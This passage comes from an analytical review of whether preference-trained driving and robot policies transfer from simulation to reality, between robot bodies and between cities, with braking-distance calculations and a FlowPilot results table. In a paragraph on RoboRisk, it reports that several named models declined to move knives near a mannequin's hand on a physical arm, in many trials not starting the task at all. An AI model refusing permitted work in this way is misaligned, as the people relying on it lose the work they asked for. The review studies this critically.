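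The first difficulty is that a curve of this kind leaves out pedestrians the detector misses, because they have no confidence score. Suppose 100 people are crossing in each set of images, and the detector finds 95 of them in CARLA and 70 on real streets. If nine out of ten of its reports are correct at every confidence level in both sets, the curves would match perfectly, even though the detector would miss five people in CARLA and 30 on real streets.

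Equal miss rates on CARLA and real images wouldn't show that the results carry over either. The CARLA runs used the simulator's own perfect records, so comparing the two sets of images doesn't test the effect of replacing those records with an imperfect camera. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in both settings would pass the comparison, but a controller proved never to drive at a pedestrian could then drive at one the detector missed. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk in every frame until the car is very close.

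The argument fails even if the detector is perfect, because the controller's facts contain no distances and the proofs ignore braking distance. A car travelling at 8 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops within 12 metres. On a wet road, it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 20 metres. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the controller selects "stop" and satisfies the same rules on both roads, but the car hits the pedestrian on the wet one.

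People who react to the car are less of a problem for the formal proof than for a simulator test. The percentages measured in CARLA cover only the reactions that somebody programmed. For the proof, the developers describe a cautious version of the junction model in which any situation can follow any other, which would include a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and goes back. However, whether she hesitates depends partly on how fast the car is approaching, and the action "go straight" covers both a car that creeps forward and one that doesn't slow down.

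The argument supports a narrower claim, that a controller given correct facts will choose actions that obey the rules in either setting. This is useful for checking plans, but it doesn't show how often a real car would receive correct facts or carry out its chosen actions in time.

RoboRisk directly compares simulation with a physical robot, and the results differed in an unexpected direction. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people. On the physical arm, those two models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or placed a small knife near it. In many trials they didn't begin the required movement. Zhu and colleagues call this the *Human-Presence Gap*. The finding rests on fewer than 20 trials, some of them with the added safety layer, and the person was probably a half-body mannequin, which is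 on the list of props.

The gap could still mislead a trainer who saw only the simulation into thinking that the models needed more caution around people. Preference pairs written to teach that caution could make a model that already refuses to move on the physical robot even less useful there.

The harm rates are harder to compare. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 18.5% of simulated runs and 5 of 13 physical runs, but the tasks weren't identical, and the physical result is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 68%.

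None of these models received preference training in the simulator, so the comparison shows that behaviour can change between settings, but not whether a trained improvement carries over. FlowPilot's street trial doesn't show this either, because its takeover data came from both real robots and a simulator. Cai and colleagues also point out that robot navigation around people lacks standard tests of performance in deployment. A good test for DPO-AF would run the controllers from before and after training on a closed track, with a real camera, real brakes and a moving dummy that reacts to the car. If the trained controller missed fewer stops than the earlier one both in CARLA and on the track, the improvement would have carried over.

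### From one robot to another

The most detailed evidence on changing machines comes from the simulated tests of FlowPilot, the camera-based pavement policy. He and colleagues used three robot configurations. R0 matches the average camera and dynamics of the wheeled robots in the training data. R1 and R2 have altered dynamics and cameras, with changes such as a 20% difference in focal length. Each trial covered 20 metres of pavement with obstacles, and each method had 300 trials. The table gives rates before and after preference training:

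| Robot | Takeover frames collected | Success | Collision | Left the pavement | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 46,000 | 0.42 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.31 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| R1 | 50,000 | 0.29 → 0.44 | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.07 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| R2 | 91,000 | 0.24 → 0.35 | 0.21 → 0.49 | 0.01 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.63 |

Before preference training, the same policy succeeded in 42% of trials on R0 but only 24% on R2. Training raised success on every robot, and if each robot had its own 300 trials, gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But every robot also received its own takeover data, so the experiment shows that the method can adapt a policy to a new robot, not that preferences learned on R0 help R1 or R2.

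He and colleagues could test that by running the policy they already trained on R0's takeovers, unchanged, on R1 and R2. If it succeeded more often than the original policy did (29% on R1 and 24% on R2), some of what it had learned would have carried over.

On R2, the collision rate more than doubled after preference training. Part of the rise came from the robot travelling further, but it also went from colliding about once every 40 metres to about once every 26.

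The rest of the table suggests that, for R2, training mostly replaced timeouts with other kinds of failure. The original policy's successes, collisions and departures from the pavement add up to only 46% of trials, while the trained policy's add up to 100%. If each trial had one outcome, the robot ran out of time in 54% of trials before training and in none afterwards. Collisions rose by 28 percentage points and departures from the pavement by 15, while successes rose by only 11.

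The way the takeovers worked may have contributed. A program acted as the operator, although the main text and the appendix name different programs. According to the appendix, it took over when the robot approached a collision or the pavement's edge, or when the policy's planned path differed from a reference route by more than a metre on average. If the reference moves at a walking pace of 1.1 metres per second, a plan to stand still for four seconds differs from it by 2.2 metres on average. Standing still would then trigger a takeover and become the rejected behaviour. That is reasonable when the robot is stuck behind a bin, but it could also train the robot not to wait for pedestrians. The description of the test scenes mentions obstacles but no pedestrians, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

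The reference model was essential. Without the terms that keep the policy close to it, success on R0 was 29%, below the 42% achieved before preference training. Success fell to 21% on R1 and reached 26% on R2, barely above the starting point. Ordinary imitation of the program did no better on average, succeeding 22%, 27% and 28% of the time, although it used 265,000 frames for each robot. Most of the skill these robots share seems to come from the original recordings, and preference training helps only if it preserves that skill.

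He and colleagues also adapted FlowPilot to two physical robots, using about two hours of data from a wheeled robot and another two from a robot dog. In tests on recordings from the same robots, the average error at the end of the planned path fell from 3.11 to 1.67 for the wheeled robot and from 2.99 to 0.91 for the dog. These tests were open-loop, and each policy was again trained on data from the robot it was tested on. FlowPilot outputs points to drive through and leaves the leg or wheel movements to a separate controller, which makes it easier to move between machines than a model that outputs motor commands.

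Robot arms may need less data. Parada states that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot, adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. It builds on motion transfer, a technique from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). But these examples are used to train skills, and a robot that has learned to pack a box with new arms may no longer slow down near people. Tests with the second version of ASIMOV found that models have trouble staying within the limits of a particular robot body, so developers should repeat the safety tests after each adaptation.

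A preference can stay the same while the movements that satisfy it change. Suppose raters want a robot to stop a metre before the crossing. At walking pace, a light robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.6 metres to stop, while a heavily loaded one that brakes at only 0.3 needs 2 metres. If the loaded robot starts braking at the same point as the light one, it stops 40 centimetres into the crossing. IoTGPT avoided a similar problem in the home by storing "cool for sleeping" instead of an air-conditioner setting. For a pavement robot, the equivalent would be to learn the preferred stopping point and let each machine's controller calculate when to brake.

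### From one place to another

A change of city can alter both the traffic rules and what people expect of each other. The written rules are easier to adapt to. The DPO-AF paper acknowledges that a driving model may need country-specific rules and conventions, and its method can take a new set of rules. It would need a new set in Britain, because Rule 5, on right turns, suits places where traffic keeps to the right. Where traffic keeps to the left, the equivalent turn is a left turn and the dangerous car comes from the right instead of the left, so a controller that obeyed the original rule perfectly would check the wrong direction.

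Customs are harder because nobody has written them all down. Drivers in one city may stop for anyone standing at the kerb, while pedestrians elsewhere may expect to wait for a gap, or may step out and rely on the cars to slow down. A car whose policy has learned to stop for people at the kerb could hold up traffic where pedestrians expect to wait, because the car and the pedestrian would each wait for the other.

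The difference can also make a learned preference physically impossible to follow. Suppose people in one city step out only when an approaching car is at least five seconds away, and raters there prefer gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 8 metres per second, the car is at least 40 metres away and needs about 25 metres to stop, including half a second to react. In a city where people step out two seconds ahead of the car, it has only 16 metres. It can still stop in time by braking at 4 metres per second squared, but it learned from the raters' labels to avoid braking that hard.

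FlowPilot's recordings come from several cities, but He and colleagues don't give results by city. Multi-PrefDrive's two CARLA towns have different roads, but nothing in the published comparison suggests that their pedestrians follow different customs. The comparison of Spanish and Australian participants measured how people felt about automated vehicles and didn't involve a trained policy. None of these results shows whether a preference for yielding learned in one place works in another.

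In a fair test, trainers would collect labels in two cities, train one policy on each set from the same starting model, and run both policies in both cities on the same kind of robot. Local pedestrians would judge the crossings without knowing which policy controlled the robot, and researchers would measure distances and missed stops. If the policy trained in the other city did about as well as the local one, the preferences would have carried over. If both policies did badly in the same city, the cause would more likely be something other than the preferences, such as unfamiliar kerbs or poor light.

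Researchers could first run this test entirely in simulation, keeping the streets and the robot the same and changing only how large a gap in traffic the pedestrians accept and whether they wait for a car to slow down. This would cost little, put nobody at risk, and remove the differences in road design that make real cities hard to compare. The simulation would be only as realistic as the programmed customs, so researchers would need recordings of how people cross in each city to set the gaps.
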